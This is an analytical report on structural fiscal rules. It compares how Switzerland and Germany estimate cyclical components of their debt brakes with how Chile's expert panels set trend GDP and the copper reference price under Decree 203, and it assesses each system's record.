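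Schmassmann and colleagues agreed that a surplus in 2022 would be premature for economic policy, but pointed out that the constitution might require one. The pandemic slump had no boom of similar size to offset it. If the government waited until output exceeded its true potential before running surpluses, it might never make up for the deficits. After a one-sided shock like this, a rule that requires the budget to balance over time conflicts with a rule that follows the true state of the economy, and a better estimate of potential output does not remove the conflict.

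Since 2022 the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs has estimated trend GDP with the European Commission's production function. *Bundesfinanzen 2022* (2021), by the main Swiss business federation, economiesuisse, reports that the rule allowed a cyclical deficit of just over 600 million francs in 2022. Some of the difference arose because the forecast fall in GDP had shrunk to 3.8% by October 2020. The choice of method also mattered a great deal. Schmassmann and colleagues found that raising λ from 100 to 500 would have removed almost all of the premature surplus.

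They had recommended raising λ or adding data on short-time work (jobs with temporarily reduced hours) to the filter. The government instead chose a method they had criticised. The production function estimates normal unemployment from the link between unemployment and wage or price pressure, and in Swiss data that link had lost much of its validity. They were also surprised to find that the complex methods gave a more volatile trend than the filter, although the filter's advantage shrank under another measure of volatility.

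### Did the Swiss deficits and surpluses cancel out?

For a rule to be symmetrical, the deficits it allows in slumps must match the surpluses it requires in booms. The modified filter fully meets this condition when it is applied to a complete series afterwards, but Geier (2012), in *Application of the Swiss Fiscal Rule to Artificial Data*, cautions that it may not do so in real time. On pre-pandemic data, Schmassmann and colleagues found that the condition held reasonably well even when they used only the data up to each budget year. However, they assumed perfect forecasts for that year, which makes every method they tested look better than it would in practice.

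The record under the production function is too short to judge. In the Swiss Federal Council's figures, the cyclical factor is above 1 in every year from 2024 to 2029, which allows deficits totalling 2.6 billion francs. The finance administration expects the factor to reach exactly 1 in 2030. Official forecasts usually show output gaps closing and seldom predict booms, so this pattern is only weak evidence of a bias. But no current plan includes the surpluses that would offset these deficits.

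Federal debt still fell, from 28.2% of GDP just before the rule took effect to 19.5% ten years later (Beljean and Geier, *The Swiss Debt Brake*, 2013). In francs, it shrank by about 12 billion. It would have stayed constant in francs if the cyclical terms had cancelled out and the government had spent up to the ceiling every year. But spending was usually below the ceiling, and by the end of 2019 the compensation account held a credit of almost 28 billion francs.

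The government must use such surpluses to reduce debt and cannot spend them later. Critics attack this requirement in the Schweizerischer Städteverband's *Wie steht es wirklich um den Schweizer Staatshaushalt*. It makes the debt brake stricter than a rule that only requires the budget to balance over time, regardless of the cyclical factor. Falling debt is therefore poor evidence that the factor was accurate. IMK (2012), a study from a German institute close to the trade unions, attributes much of Switzerland's fiscal success to causes other than the debt brake.

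### How Germany calculates its cyclical component

Germany adopted its own debt brake in 2009 and first applied it to the federal budget for 2011. The federal government may borrow 0.35% of GDP a year in structural terms. A cyclical component raises this limit in a slump and lowers it in a boom:

permitted borrowing = 0.35% of GDP − (0.203 × output gap in euros)

The formula excludes financial transactions such as loans and share purchases, which the rule treats separately. The output gap comes from a method based on the EU's production function. The semi-elasticity of 0.203 is lower than the European average of 0.5 because it covers only the federal budget.

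For 2025, the cyclical component allowed €18.2 billion of borrowing, according to a statement to the German parliament by the economist Philippa Sigl-Gloeckner. Dividing by 0.203 gives an output gap of about €90 billion, or roughly 2% of GDP. Each further percentage point in the estimated output gap allows almost €9 billion more borrowing.

After the budget year, the finance ministry updates the cyclical component for actual GDP but keeps the semi-elasticity and the estimate of potential output from the time of the budget. Suppose the ministry expected an output gap of −1% and GDP turns out 1% lower than forecast. The updated gap is −2%, and permitted borrowing rises by almost €9 billion. Even if economists now think the loss is permanent and have cut their estimate of potential output by the same 1%, which would bring the gap back to −1%, the ministry still uses −2%.

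This solves one of the problems that Ireland and Spain illustrate, because a later revision of potential output cannot put a past German budget in breach. But it does not make the original estimate more accurate, and the revised figure applies in full to the next budget. In the example, the government keeps the extra room for the past year but loses it when it plans the next, possibly while the economy is still weak.

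### The change of 2024 and the dispute over potential output

In 2024 the German government revised its method for estimating potential output. The new method counts more of the past decade's immigration as labour the economy can employ. This raised estimated potential output and widened the measured slack, with no change in the actual workforce, factories or tax receipts. *„Modernisierung“ der Schuldenbremse* (2025), published by Stiftung Marktwirtschaft, a think tank that supports the debt brake, estimates that the revision increased permitted federal borrowing by €3–4 billion. At a semi-elasticity of 0.203, a rise of less than half a percent in estimated potential output is enough to produce that amount.

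Critics of the German method say it still understates potential output. Its estimates of normal participation, working hours and unemployment start from past behaviour, which depends partly on policy. If a shortage of childcare keeps many parents in part-time work for years, the trend treats their short hours as normal. The rule then allows less borrowing, including for the childcare places that would raise their hours. Some critics therefore want to measure potential output at full employment. Others object on legal grounds that neither the statute nor the regulation settles all the statistical assumptions, so technical experts make choices worth billions of euros without parliamentary debate.

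Stiftung Marktwirtschaft replies that proposals of this kind generally aim to make the economy look underused so that the state can borrow more. It also considers some of the assumptions behind the 2024 change open to dispute. It denies that the old rule deprived the country of investment, since federal and state investment rose from the mid-2000s until the pandemic, while public debt fell from 82% of GDP in 2010 to below 60% in 2019.

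The critics are right that past policy shapes the estimate. But economies are below full employment most of the time, so using it as the benchmark, as they propose, would produce a negative gap in most years. With an average gap of −1%, the cyclical component would allow borrowing of about 0.2% of GDP a year on average, on top of the structural 0.35%. That may be a sensible amount for Germany, but it would no longer be cyclical, and parliament could permit it more openly by raising the structural limit.

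Germany's federal rule does not require the cyclical components to cancel out. Its control account adds up the differences between actual and permitted borrowing, and permitted borrowing already includes the cyclical component. Rietzler and Paetz (2025), in a report for Thuringia's finance ministry, examine the symmetry of German output gaps and discuss a "symmetry account", which would track the cyclical components themselves. Without such an account, persistent overestimates of potential output can keep adding to the debt without any budget breaking the rule.

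### What the commission proposed

In March 2025 parliament loosened the debt brake much more than any change of method had. According to Dullien (2026), in *Reform der Schuldenbremse*, parliament gave the states their own structural limit of 0.35% of GDP, created a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate protection, and exempted defence spending above 1% of GDP. It left the cyclical adjustment in place. By Sigl-Gloeckner's figures, the cyclical component made up only about 11% of all permitted borrowing in 2025, which in her view makes the idea of a rule guided by the cycle absurd.

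In July 2025 the government set up an expert commission to propose further changes that would permanently allow more investment (Feld 2026, *Für eine Schuldenbremse mit Biss*). By June 2026 the commission was considering a "breathing" debt brake in a last attempt at agreement, according to a report in the business daily Handelsblatt summarised in *Expertenkommission erwägt atmende Schuldenbremse* (2026). The attempt apparently failed. On 6 July n-tv's *Bericht* (2026) reported that two rival recommendations were expected, and two days later n-tv's *Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen* (2026) put the number at three.

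### Where the political choice went

Fixed formulas took some decisions away from finance ministries. The Swiss kept the smoothing parameter λ and the data window unchanged through the financial crisis of 2008, and no Swiss finance minister could redate the cycle the way Brown's Treasury did. It is also harder to tailor a formula to a single budget, because a new formula still applies in later years, when it may hurt the government that introduced it.

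The choice of formula remained political, or at least open to suspicion. Switzerland replaced its filter when the old one was about to require a surplus, and Germany raised its estimate of potential output when money was short. As in Britain, the changes were convenient but also defensible. The Swiss finance administration had been studying alternatives before the pandemic because it found the trend too volatile, and Germany's higher estimate reflected real immigration into its labour force.

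Governments also exempted spending from the formula. The Swiss budget for 2026 classifies 600 million francs of spending on refugees from Ukraine as extraordinary, which puts it outside the ceiling. If this were counted as ordinary spending, the budget would exceed the ceiling by almost 500 million francs. 2026 is the seventh year in a row with extraordinary spending, which the law reserves for exceptional events beyond the government's control. Germany's exemptions are far larger, but they required a two-thirds majority in both chambers of parliament and were easier for voters to see than a new assumption about working hours.

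Even supporters of strict formulas disagree about whether a formula needs independent oversight. Schmassmann and colleagues hoped that a simple enough method would make a fiscal council unnecessary. Stiftung Marktwirtschaft, which has watched German governments adjust a more complicated method, wants more money and powers for the independent board that monitors Germany's public finances.

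## Chile's expert panels: how the trend parameters are set

Switzerland and Germany fixed their formulas in advance but left the inputs to government officials. In Chile the finance ministry also writes the formula, but two panels of outside experts supply the variables that leave more room for discretion, as Mario Marcel, then finance minister, told the experts in July 2025 (Ministerio de Hacienda, 2025). Every year the ministry uses their forecasts to calculate two trend parameters. One is trend GDP, which since 2022 covers only the economy outside mining. The other is the reference copper price, the forecast ten-year average that the rule treats as normal.

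### From a voluntary rule to Decree 203

Chile needs the second parameter because copper makes its revenue volatile. *Fiscal Rule and Public Investment in Chile* (Fuentes, Schmidt-Hebbel and Soto, 2021) calculates that the government collects about six times as much from the rest of the economy as from mining, but that mining revenue is about twice as volatile. Chile first tried to correct for this in 1985, when the World Bank made a copper stabilisation fund a condition of a loan. The state copper company Codelco paid profits above a reference level into the fund, and the government drew on it when profits were low.

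In 2001 the government chose to adopt a rule for the whole structural balance, without passing a law. Fuentes and colleagues think it probably wanted to return to surplus after three years of deficits and to resist interest groups' demands for more spending. The ministry soon began to consult outsiders to make the rule more credible. The ministry dates the first consultation to 2002. This fits with *Resultados del Comité Consultivo del PIB No Minero Tendencial 2022* (2022), in which the budget office, Dipres, counts the 2022 round as the 21st in a row. Fuentes and colleagues, however, give 2001 for the trend GDP panel and 2003 for the copper panel.

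A 2006 law made the consultation a legal duty. The law, reproduced in Ministerio de Hacienda's *Metodología vigente de los parámetros estructurales*, requires the ministry to set out in a decree how it gathers the opinion of independent experts, but leaves the formula and the target to the government. An annual report described the method for the seven years before 2019, when the ministry put it into a decree that provides for panels of 12 to 16 members. That same year the Autonomous Fiscal Council, which has its own budget, replaced an advisory body that had lacked independence and funding.

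The ministry changed the trend GDP method in 2022 and amended the rules again in 2023 and 2024. The current rules are in Decree 203, Ministerio de Hacienda's *Aprueba metodología, procedimiento y publicación del cálculo del balance estructural* (2026), which appeared on 4 July 2026 and applies from the 2026 budget year. The decree keeps the panels but changes how the government uses their copper price to calculate structural revenue.

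### From ten annual prices to one reference price

The budget office, Dipres, asks each copper expert to forecast the metal's average London Metal Exchange price for each of the next ten years. The experts answer in US cents per pound at budget-year prices, and all use the same US inflation forecast. The office then averages each expert's ten prices, drops the experts with the highest and lowest averages, and takes the mean of the rest, rounded to the nearest cent.

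For the 2027 budget, 24 of the 25 invited experts submitted copper price forecasts, according to Dipres' *Resultados del Comité Consultivo del Precio de Referencia del Cobre 2026* (2026). The experts' average forecasts ranged from 414.7 to 631.0 US cents a pound. Excluding the highest and lowest, the mean was 537.3 cents, so the reference price was set at US$5.37. The reference price for the 2026 budget was US$4.38, according to El Mostrador's *Presupuesto 2027* (2026).

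Dropping the two extreme estimates made little difference in 2026, when the mean of all 24 was 536.1 cents. The trimmed mean limits how far one expert can move the reference price. If the most optimistic expert had submitted 2,000 cents instead of 631, a plain average would have risen by 57 cents, while the trimmed mean would have stayed the same. It gives less protection against two experts who act together. If the two most optimistic experts had both submitted 2,000 cents, the office would have dropped only one of their estimates, and the reference price would have risen by about 62 cents.

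The ten-year average also dampens the effect of today's price, because a price spike that an expert expects to last one year raises only one of the ten annual forecasts being averaged. One expert forecast 646 cents for 2027 but only 359 cents for 2036, for an average of 484.

The experts used different methods. One fitted a regression of the price on copper stocks, production, consumption and the exchange rate. Another averaged the prices that mining companies had assumed in their project studies that year, and a third derived expected prices from futures contracts going back to 1959. Agreement among them is therefore stronger evidence than it was in Ireland, where three institutions reached similar answers with essentially the same method. But the expert with the second-lowest forecast said it rested on a deliberately conservative assumption about the next decade, although the decree asks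 only for an estimate. The panel procedure cannot distinguish such caution from a real expectation of lower prices.

### The copper adjustment

The decree applies the reference price to the money that Codelco actually transfers to the government:

structural revenue = actual transfers × (reference price ÷ market price)^1.46

The exponent is an elasticity, so transfers rise by about 1.46% when the copper price rises by 1%. It is above 1, probably because Codelco's costs do not rise in proportion to the price, so its profits change by a larger percentage than the price.

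The table shows the result for transfers of 100 and a market price of US$6.00. That price is realistic, since Cochilco, the state copper commission, expected an average of US$5.95 for 2026 in its *Informe de Tendencias del Mercado del Cobre* (2026).

| Reference price | Structural revenue | Treated as a temporary windfall |
|---|---|---|
| US$4.15 (lowest expert in 2026) | 58 | 42 |
| US$4.38 (2026 budget) | 63 | 37 |
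| US$5.37 (2027 budget) | 85 | 15 |
| US$6.31 (highest expert in 2026) | 108 | −8 |

The structural balance target determines how much the government may spend on top of its structural revenue. Raising the reference price from US$4.38 to US$5.37 therefore lets it spend 22 of the 100 that it would otherwise have saved, although Codelco has transferred no more money. *Cobre, “el salvavidas” de Jorge Quiroz que le da un mayor espacio* (Alonso, 2026) reports expert estimates of about US$2 billion in additional structural revenue for the whole budget.

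The formula also applies when copper is cheap. If the market price falls to US$4.00, transfers of 100 count as 154 at the new reference price and as 114 at the old one. The government may borrow the difference between structural and actual revenue. If the reference price is too high, the government saves too little in good years and borrows too much in bad ones.

For taxes on ten large private mines, the decree uses the same formula with an elasticity of 1.17. No expert panel covers lithium revenue. Instead, the budget office averages the previous seven years' lithium revenue as a share of GDP, and the government may not count anything above that average as structural. Revenue below the average is not adjusted, so this part of the rule is cautious.

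The previous copper formula, as Dipres explained in February 2026, compared two theoretical amounts of sales revenue, one at the price Codelco expected and the other at the reference price. *Ajuste cíclico de los ingresos por cobre bruto*, the Dipres study behind that explanation, traces how the mix of Codelco's payments has changed with copper prices and new laws, including a mining royalty that replaced an earlier tax in 2024. Because the old formula did not start from Codelco's actual payments, in a year when Codelco sold copper at a high price but transferred little profit, it could subtract a windfall that the government had never received.

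### Trend GDP: the experts forecast, the filter estimates

The copper experts forecast the parameter itself. Members of the trend GDP panel forecast variables that statisticians will later measure, rather than trend GDP for the budget year. These variables are non-mining GDP and unemployment in each quarter up to the end of the budget year, and inflation for one year longer. In August 2026 all 25 experts replied, according to Dipres' *Resultados del Comité Consultivo del PIB No Minero Tendencial 2026* (2026).

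The ministry takes a trimmed mean for each variable and each quarter separately, so an expert whose output forecast is trimmed in one quarter can still count in the next. It adds these means to the historical data and runs the series through a filter that economists at the International Monetary Fund published in 2015. The Hodrick–Prescott filter uses only output, whereas this one also uses inflation and unemployment. If inflation is rising and unemployment is low, it tends to place output above trend.

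This extra information may help, but Orphanides and van Norden found that adding inflation did not make US estimates more reliable. Chile's series end with forecasts, which are the usual remedy for the end-point problem. Schmassmann and colleagues rejected that remedy for Switzerland because officials could skew the forecasts. Chile reduces that risk by asking outsiders for the forecasts, and those for output and unemployment stop at the end of the budget year.

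For the four years after the budget year, the experts do estimate trend growth directly. Each expert uses a production function with parameters that the ministry supplies. The ministry then applies the trimmed mean of their growth rates to the level of trend GDP from the filter. In 2026 the filter gave trend growth of 2.6% for 2027, and the production function gave 2.2% to 2.3% a year for 2028 to 2031.

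Before 2022 the experts forecast investment, the labour force and productivity. The ministry calculated a separate trend GDP from each expert's forecasts and averaged the results. In 2019 the ministry showed the experts its equations but had still not published the manual with the full calculation. It now publishes the filter's code, the data and the experts' replies, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

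In the last step, the ministry adjusts revenue for the output gap by multiplying each kind of tax by the ratio of trend to actual GDP raised to that tax's elasticity. The elasticity is 1.04 for value-added and other indirect taxes and 2.39 for advance payments of income tax. If output is 1% above trend, the rule treats about 1% of indirect taxes as temporary, but more than 2% of the advance payments. For taxes that people declare annually, the ministry uses the previous year's gap. The rule does not adjust spending for the cycle. Fuentes and colleagues note that Chile spends little on unemployment benefits, so its spending hardly responds to a slump.

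### Who sits on the panels

Experts apply to two public registers, one for each panel. They need a degree in economics, engineering, finance or a related field and seven years of experience, or fewer years with a master's degree or a doctorate. When a panel has vacancies, the ministry can ask the fiscal council for a list of candidates, and the minister appoints enough of them to bring the panel up to at least twenty members. Members serve unpaid and in a personal capacity. They must leave after six years but can return after a two-year break. The decree excludes ministers, members of Congress, mayors and government employees, except staff of state universities.

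If fewer than fifteen experts on a panel reply, the ministry must hold a second consultation. In 2019, the panels were smaller and twelve replies were enough. With more members, each has less influence on the average. If the ministry cannot find twenty eligible people, it may keep members beyond the usual six-year limit and, if necessary, run a smaller panel.

The ministry publishes the names of the invited experts and each forecast with the reasons for it, but not who made which forecast. Anonymity lets an economist at a bank or a mining company disagree with the employer's public view. It also prevents outsiders from tracking one expert's accuracy over the years or spotting a conflict of interest. One member resigned in 2022 over such a conflict involving his employer.

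The government knows who made each forecast. Copper experts email theirs to the budget office, and the minister may replace a member whose forecasts have been badly wrong over time. A minister who wanted a higher reference price could in principle use this power to remove experts who forecast low prices. The minister must first give reasons and ask for the fiscal council's opinion, but the decree does not require the minister to follow that opinion.

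The fiscal council observes the first meeting of each panel and checks the calculations. It has also tried to keep official forecasts from influencing the experts. On its advice, the budget office stopped letting the copper panel question the state copper commission at the 2025 meeting. Ministerio de Hacienda records that four of the commission's staff still attended.

### How the decree handles revisions

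The budget office calculates each year's structural balance at least seven times, first for the budget bill and last a few months after the year ends. Forecasts of actual output and copper prices change between calculations, but the office normally keeps both trend parameters at their budget values. If non-mining GDP turns out 2% lower than expected, the output gap widens by about two points, and the rule, like Germany's, allows more borrowing to cover the lost revenue.

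Chile makes an exception when the central bank revises the national accounts. If new data show that the economy has been 2% larger all along, an unchanged trend would make ordinary tax revenue look like the product of a boom. The ministry must therefore re-estimate trend GDP whenever the central bank moves the accounts to a new statistical base that changes the level of non-mining GDP, and once a year, at the final calculation, for smaller revisions. This step is automatic. The ministry runs the same filter on the new data and, for periods without data, on the experts' existing forecasts, which they may not change. Brown's Treasury had no such obligation when it redated the British economic cycle.

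Besides putting trend and actual output on the same footing, the re-estimation replaces the experts' output forecasts for the budget year with actual figures. After an unexpected slump, the filter will probably lower the trend as well, removing some of the extra room that the government seemed to have during the year. Trend GDP is therefore fixed while the government carries out the budget, but may change when the office calculates the final result.

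The government can also reopen the parameters by calling an extraordinary consultation if events give good reason to expect a large change. It must announce whether it wants to change the parameters for the current year. The fiscal council then has five working days to publish an opinion on the reasons, but the government may ignore that opinion. The decree does not define a large change, so a finance minister has some discretion over when to call a consultation.

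The decree requires two published histories for past years. The budget office recalculates the first when the elasticities or the list of mines change, using the latest GDP figures, so that years can be compared on a consistent basis. The second shows whether a government complied with the rule, so it keeps each year's final result as the office calculated it, with the data, parameters and method of the time. The office may correct mistakes in this second history but may not change it because of later revisions or a new method.

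The choice of method can change the estimated structural deficit a good deal. Consejo Fiscal Autónomo's *Informe semestral sobre el ejercicio de sus funciones y atribuciones* (2026) gives the 2025 deficit as 3.7% of GDP under the method then in force and 3.1% under the proposed new one. Under the decree's definition, the unchanged historical series should keep the 3.7% figure.

Expert forecasts do not prevent later revisions to the trend either. Dipres put trend GDP for 2012 at 3.7% below actual output in its 2022 record and at 5.1% below in its 2026 record. The two records imply almost the same actual output, so nearly all of the revision came from the trend, more than ten years after 2012.

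The unchanged history prevents later estimates from reversing old verdicts, as they did for Ireland and Spain. Its figures are not strictly real-time estimates, because the office fixes each one after the year has ended. Anyone judging the original budget decision has to use the first of the seven calculations.

### What the panels do not decide

The panels supply forecasts, and nearly everything else remains with the government.

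| Decision | Who makes it | Role of the fiscal council |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of copper prices, output, unemployment and inflation | The panels | Proposes candidates and observes |
| Calculation of the trend parameters | Finance ministry and budget office | Checks it |
| Formula and filter | Finance ministry, by decree | Sees changes first and can propose its own |
| Elasticities and list of private mines | Finance minister, by resolution | Sees them first |
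| Revenue forecasts | Finance ministry and budget office | Monitors them but does not assess the forecasting methods |
| Target for the structural balance | The government | Gives an opinion |

Power over the formula can matter more than the panels' forecasts. For 2026, the council's report gives a structural deficit of 3.7% of GDP under the old method and 2.8% under the proposal that preceded Decree 203. The change of method therefore lowered the estimated deficit by 0.9% of GDP, with the same experts and reference price. The US$2 billion from the higher reference price for 2027 is only about 0.5% of GDP.

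The change helped the government, which had announced a target of −2.6% for 2026 to go with the new method. But the change did not come from the ministry alone. In April 2026 the council had criticised the old method because it could make the structural balance overreact to technical assumptions, according to Diario Financiero's *CFA entrega recomendaciones para perfeccionar regla que rige el gasto* (2026). The budget office's *Informe de Finanzas Públicas Primer Trimestre 2026* (2026) includes a recalculation that it describes as based on the council's proposals. This change was convenient, like the Swiss and German ones, but it had better support from an independent body.

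The ministry had handled a change of method much worse in 2021. According to the Consejo Fiscal Autónomo's *Análisis y recomendaciones sobre el funcionamiento de los Comités Consultivos* (2021), the ministry published a new method three days after the panels had first met. In early September, while checking the trend GDP calculation, the council found new assumptions about working hours and schooling that nobody had told it about. The ministry then returned to the old method and gave the experts one working day to revise their forecasts. The decree that restored the old method appeared the day after the results and applied retroactively.

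The council could not veto any of this, but its check revealed the new assumptions. It recommended that the ministry never again change the method during a consultation and that any public consultation on a change last four to twelve weeks. Decree 203 adopts those time limits, but it lets the ministry decide whether to consult the public and does not ban changes while the panels are at work. In 2026, however, the ministry published the decree before the panels met.

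The minister can also change structural revenue through the elasticities, but by less. Lowering the elasticity of Codelco's transfers from 1.46 to 1.17, the figure for the private mines, would raise structural revenue in the example above from 85 to 88 at a reference price of US$5.37, and from 63 to 69 at US$4.38. The budget office has to review the elasticities at least every four years, and the minister has to publish the technical reasons for any change.

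Revenue forecasts have the weakest outside check. The ministry must forecast tax revenue before it can remove the effect of the cycle, and almost all of any overestimate ends up in structural revenue. Since 2024 the Consejo Fiscal Autónomo has had a legal duty to monitor the government's fiscal projections, but it states that it does not evaluate the methods behind the revenue forecasts and that it takes unpublished inputs, such as the lithium price and the mines' tax rates, as given.

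Each new government also chooses its own target. The current one plans to reduce the structural deficit to 1.5% of GDP by 2030, and the council has sixty days to judge whether such a path is compatible with sustainable debt. The experts have no say in choosing or reviewing the target, or in what happens if the government misses it, as Chilean governments have often done since 2009.

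## Chile's record: what the panels protected and what they did not

The economist Jeffrey Frankel makes the strongest case for Chile's panels. In *A Solution to Fiscal Procyclicality* (2011), he compared official budget forecasts with actual results in 33 countries, 26 of them European. The forecasts were too optimistic on average, and more so in booms and at longer horizons. He found no such bias in Chile and gave the panels much of the credit.

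### Frankel's evidence

| | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate of the budget balance, % of GDP | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Average overestimate of GDP growth, percentage points | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Further overestimate of the balance if output is 3% above trend, % of GDP | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

*The last row multiplies Frankel's regression coefficients by three.*

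The last row matters most for a structural rule, because governments should save during booms. The bias was also larger among European governments subject to the Stability and Growth Pact, perhaps because an optimistic forecast lets a government comply on paper without cutting spending. But Chilean officials underestimated growth by 0.8 points on average.

Chile's budget depends heavily on the copper price. In Frankel's data for 1990 to 2009, the budget balance beat its forecast by 0.06% of GDP for every 1% by which the copper price exceeded the previous August's forward price. A copper price 50% above the forward price therefore corresponded to a balance about 3% of GDP better than forecast. Once he accounted for copper, surprises in GDP growth had no statistically significant effect.

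By 2008 copper cost more than four times as much as in 2001. The experts judged most of the increase temporary, and from 2006 to 2008 their estimate of the long-run price rose less than forward prices. The budget surplus reached almost 9% of GDP. The government cut its debt to 4% of GDP and saved about 12% of GDP in a sovereign wealth fund. Many voters resented this, and President Michelle Bachelet's approval rating was low in June 2008. A year later the copper price had fallen and the government was spending the savings to soften the recession. Her approval rating was then the highest of any president since the return of democracy.

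Chile clearly saved in the boom, but it is harder to say how much the panels contributed. Chile published only one-year forecasts, so the large errors found elsewhere at two and three years could not have appeared in its data. At one year, the average bias elsewhere was only 0.2% of GDP. Forecasts in South Africa, Canada and New Zealand were too pessimistic on average, so a country could avoid the bias with other institutions. The Chilean series that Frankel uses for copper also begins a decade before the panels existed. He notes too that Bachelet's government saved more in 2006–2008 than the law required, a political choice that the panels did not make.

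### The copper forecasts against the outcome

The reference price is a forecast of a ten-year average, so it can be tested fairly only after ten years. The forecasts used in the 2009 and 2013 budgets can now be tested. For recent years, Dipres' *Indicador del Balance Cíclicamente Ajustado* (2026), the official calculation of the 2025 structural balance, gives both the reference price and the market price.

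| Budget year | Reference price | Market price that year | Average market price over ten years, in budget-year prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 1.99 | 2.34 | about 2.8 |
| 2013 | 3.06 | 3.32 | about 2.8 |
| 2024 | 3.86 | 4.15 | |
| 2025 | 4.09 | 4.51 | |
| 2026 | 4.38 | 5.46 (forecast in May 2026) | |
| 2027 | 5.37 | | |

*US dollars a pound. The ten-year averages are rough calculations from annual London Metal Exchange prices and US consumer prices.*

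The experts' estimate of the copper price for 2009 was almost 30% too low, and their estimate for 2013 was about 9% too high. The average price they were trying to forecast was nearly the same in both cases, but their estimate rose by more than half in four years. The price spike of 2008 did not sway them, but they gradually came to see high prices as normal, not long before copper fell to about US$2.20 in 2016.

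The experts' 2008 estimate was far too low as a ten-year forecast, although Frankel, writing in 2011, thought they had been right because the copper price fell the next year. The mistake was fortunate, because Chile saved more than an accurate forecast would have required and then needed the money in the recession. The savings from the boom are therefore poor evidence that the panel forecast well, though they are better evidence that it was willing to disappoint a government and a public that wanted to spend.

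More recently the experts have again been cautious. The reference price was 7% below the market price in 2024, 9% below in 2025 and about 20% below the forecast for 2026.

### Trend growth

The other panel made a larger mistake. It estimated trend growth near 5% in 2013, but the economy grew by only about 2% a year from 2014 to 2019. By the mid-2020s its estimates were between 2% and 2.6%, though they now exclude mining.

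Dipres shows that the cyclical adjustment raised structural revenue above actual revenue throughout 2013–2020, mainly because output was below its estimated trend. In some of those years copper was also below its reference price, and in 2020 the pandemic caused a real slump. Still, eight years of output below trend suggest the trend was overestimated.

The 2025 accounts show roughly how much such an error costs. Output that year was 0.6% above trend, so the budget office deducted about 0.16% of GDP from tax revenue. An error of 1% in trend GDP therefore changes structural revenue by roughly a quarter of a percent of GDP. If the trend was 2% too high on average from 2013 to 2020, the rule allowed about 4% of GDP in extra borrowing over those years. That is a lot of money, but only a small part of the rise in public debt from 4% of GDP after the copper boom to a projected 43% in 2026.

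The panels' independence could not have prevented this error. The experts had the same data as the ministry, and at the end of a long copper boom they expected its growth rates to last. The European Commission had made much the same mistake about Ireland.

### The copper revision of September 2026

The reference price for the 2027 budget, set in September 2026, was 23% higher than the previous one, and the increase added an estimated US$2 billion to structural revenue. It matters whether the experts had learned something new about the next ten years or had only followed the market.

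Using data from 1784 to 2009, Frankel estimated that the inflation-adjusted price of copper closes about 13% of the distance to its long-run trend each year. He calculated that detecting a return of roughly this speed would take about 170 years of data, so a forecaster who looks at only a few decades will find no clear sign that high prices fall back. But the 13% estimate assumes a long-run trend, which slopes downwards in his data. Without the trend, the estimate drops to less than 4% a year and is no longer statistically significant by the usual test for such series.

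If the price rises by 10% today, the average for the next ten years should rise by about 5% at the faster speed and about 8% at the slower one. Copper cost about US$4.40 in mid-2025, when the experts set the reference price for 2026. By the time they met again, the state copper commission expected an average of US$5.95 for 2026, an increase of about 35%. The reference price rose by about two-thirds as much, to US$5.37, which is between the half and four-fifths that the two speeds predict. An expert could therefore have arrived at that figure from the latest price and its history, without any news about future supply or demand.

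There may also have been such news. The *Informe de Finanzas Públicas Primer Trimestre 2026* attributes the 2025 rise in the copper price to supply restrictions and expectations about the energy transition. Supply problems usually ease as mines recover and expand, while demand for copper in power grids and electric cars could last for decades. The official explanation therefore supports a higher long-run price, but a smaller increase than in the market price.

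The revision also came when long-run forecasts are probably least reliable. Frankel found that options prices implied more uncertainty when copper was further above its long-run trend, although his data covered only 2004 to 2009, when the price was always above that trend.

The experts' forecasts seem mostly to have followed the market price of copper while staying below it. This is a defensible way to forecast copper, but it weakens the rule when it is most needed, because part of every price rise becomes money the government may spend. The trimmed mean cannot correct this, because the same market price influences all the experts.

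### Why the government missed its targets

The government set a target of −1.6% of GDP for the 2025 structural balance, and the result was −3.7%. It had also missed its 2024 target.

The panels did not cause Chile to miss its 2025 target. The actual deficit was 2.8% of GDP, with copper above its reference price and output slightly above trend. Even if the experts had been as generous as possible and treated the market price and actual output as normal, the structural deficit would have equalled the actual one, and the government would still have missed its target by 1.2 points.

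The larger problem was the budget's revenue forecast, which exceeded actual 2025 revenue by 2.9% of GDP. Part of the overestimate came from an October 2024 law against tax evasion and avoidance, which the government expected to raise 1.5% of GDP a year by 2028. Its temporary measures, mainly a tax on capital held abroad, were supposed to raise 0.22% of GDP but raised 0.03%. The estimate also used 2022 as its base year, when pandemic aid and withdrawals from pension funds had pushed up demand and tax receipts. Income tax from business groups was 7.7% of GDP in 2022, and the estimate implied 7.9% for 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

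In May 2026 the budget office cut the expected long-run revenue from the law to 0.5% of GDP. The government could have used that figure from the start, since an International Monetary Fund report from January 2023, almost two years before the law, found that similar reforms had raised around that amount, as the Consejo Fiscal Autónomo points out. Chile's revenue forecast for the law, which the panels do not make, was therefore optimistic in the way Frankel found forecasts to be in other countries.

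The government also changed its targets, using for the first time a legal clause that allows changes for "other extraordinary causes". One of the causes it named was the revenue shortfall. The fiscal council (CFA) objected that this repeated a practice of passing part of the adjustment on to later governments. It was especially worried that the new target for 2025 depended on measures whose approval by Congress was very uncertain.

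### How the 2026 projection deteriorated

The projections for 2026 worsened even faster, though under the old method part of the deterioration came from the calculation itself.

| Estimate for 2026 | Actual balance | Revenue treated as temporary | Structural balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, third quarter of 2025 | −1.5 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Report for the fourth quarter of 2025 | −1.8 | 0.8 | −2.7 |
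| May 2026, old method | −2.4 | 1.3 | −3.7 |
| May 2026, proposed method | −2.4 | 0.4 | −2.8 |

*Percent of GDP. The structural balance is the actual balance minus the temporary revenue, apart from rounding. A negative entry in the third column means that revenue was below its structural level.*

Between the budget bill and May 2026, the projected structural balance fell by about 2.6% of GDP, but the actual balance fell by only 1.0%. The Consejo Fiscal Autónomo reports that the actual balance fell mainly because expected non-mining tax revenue dropped by 1.2% of GDP, about half of it due to the lower revenue estimate for the tax law. Expected spending also rose by 0.36% of GDP, while mining revenue improved by 0.5% of GDP.

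Much of the higher spending was also foreseeable. It came from public-sector pay rises, pension contributions, interest and unpaid obligations that the budget had only partly funded. The new government of José Antonio Kast, which took office in March, cut other spending by about 0.4% of GDP, less than the extra commitments it had found.

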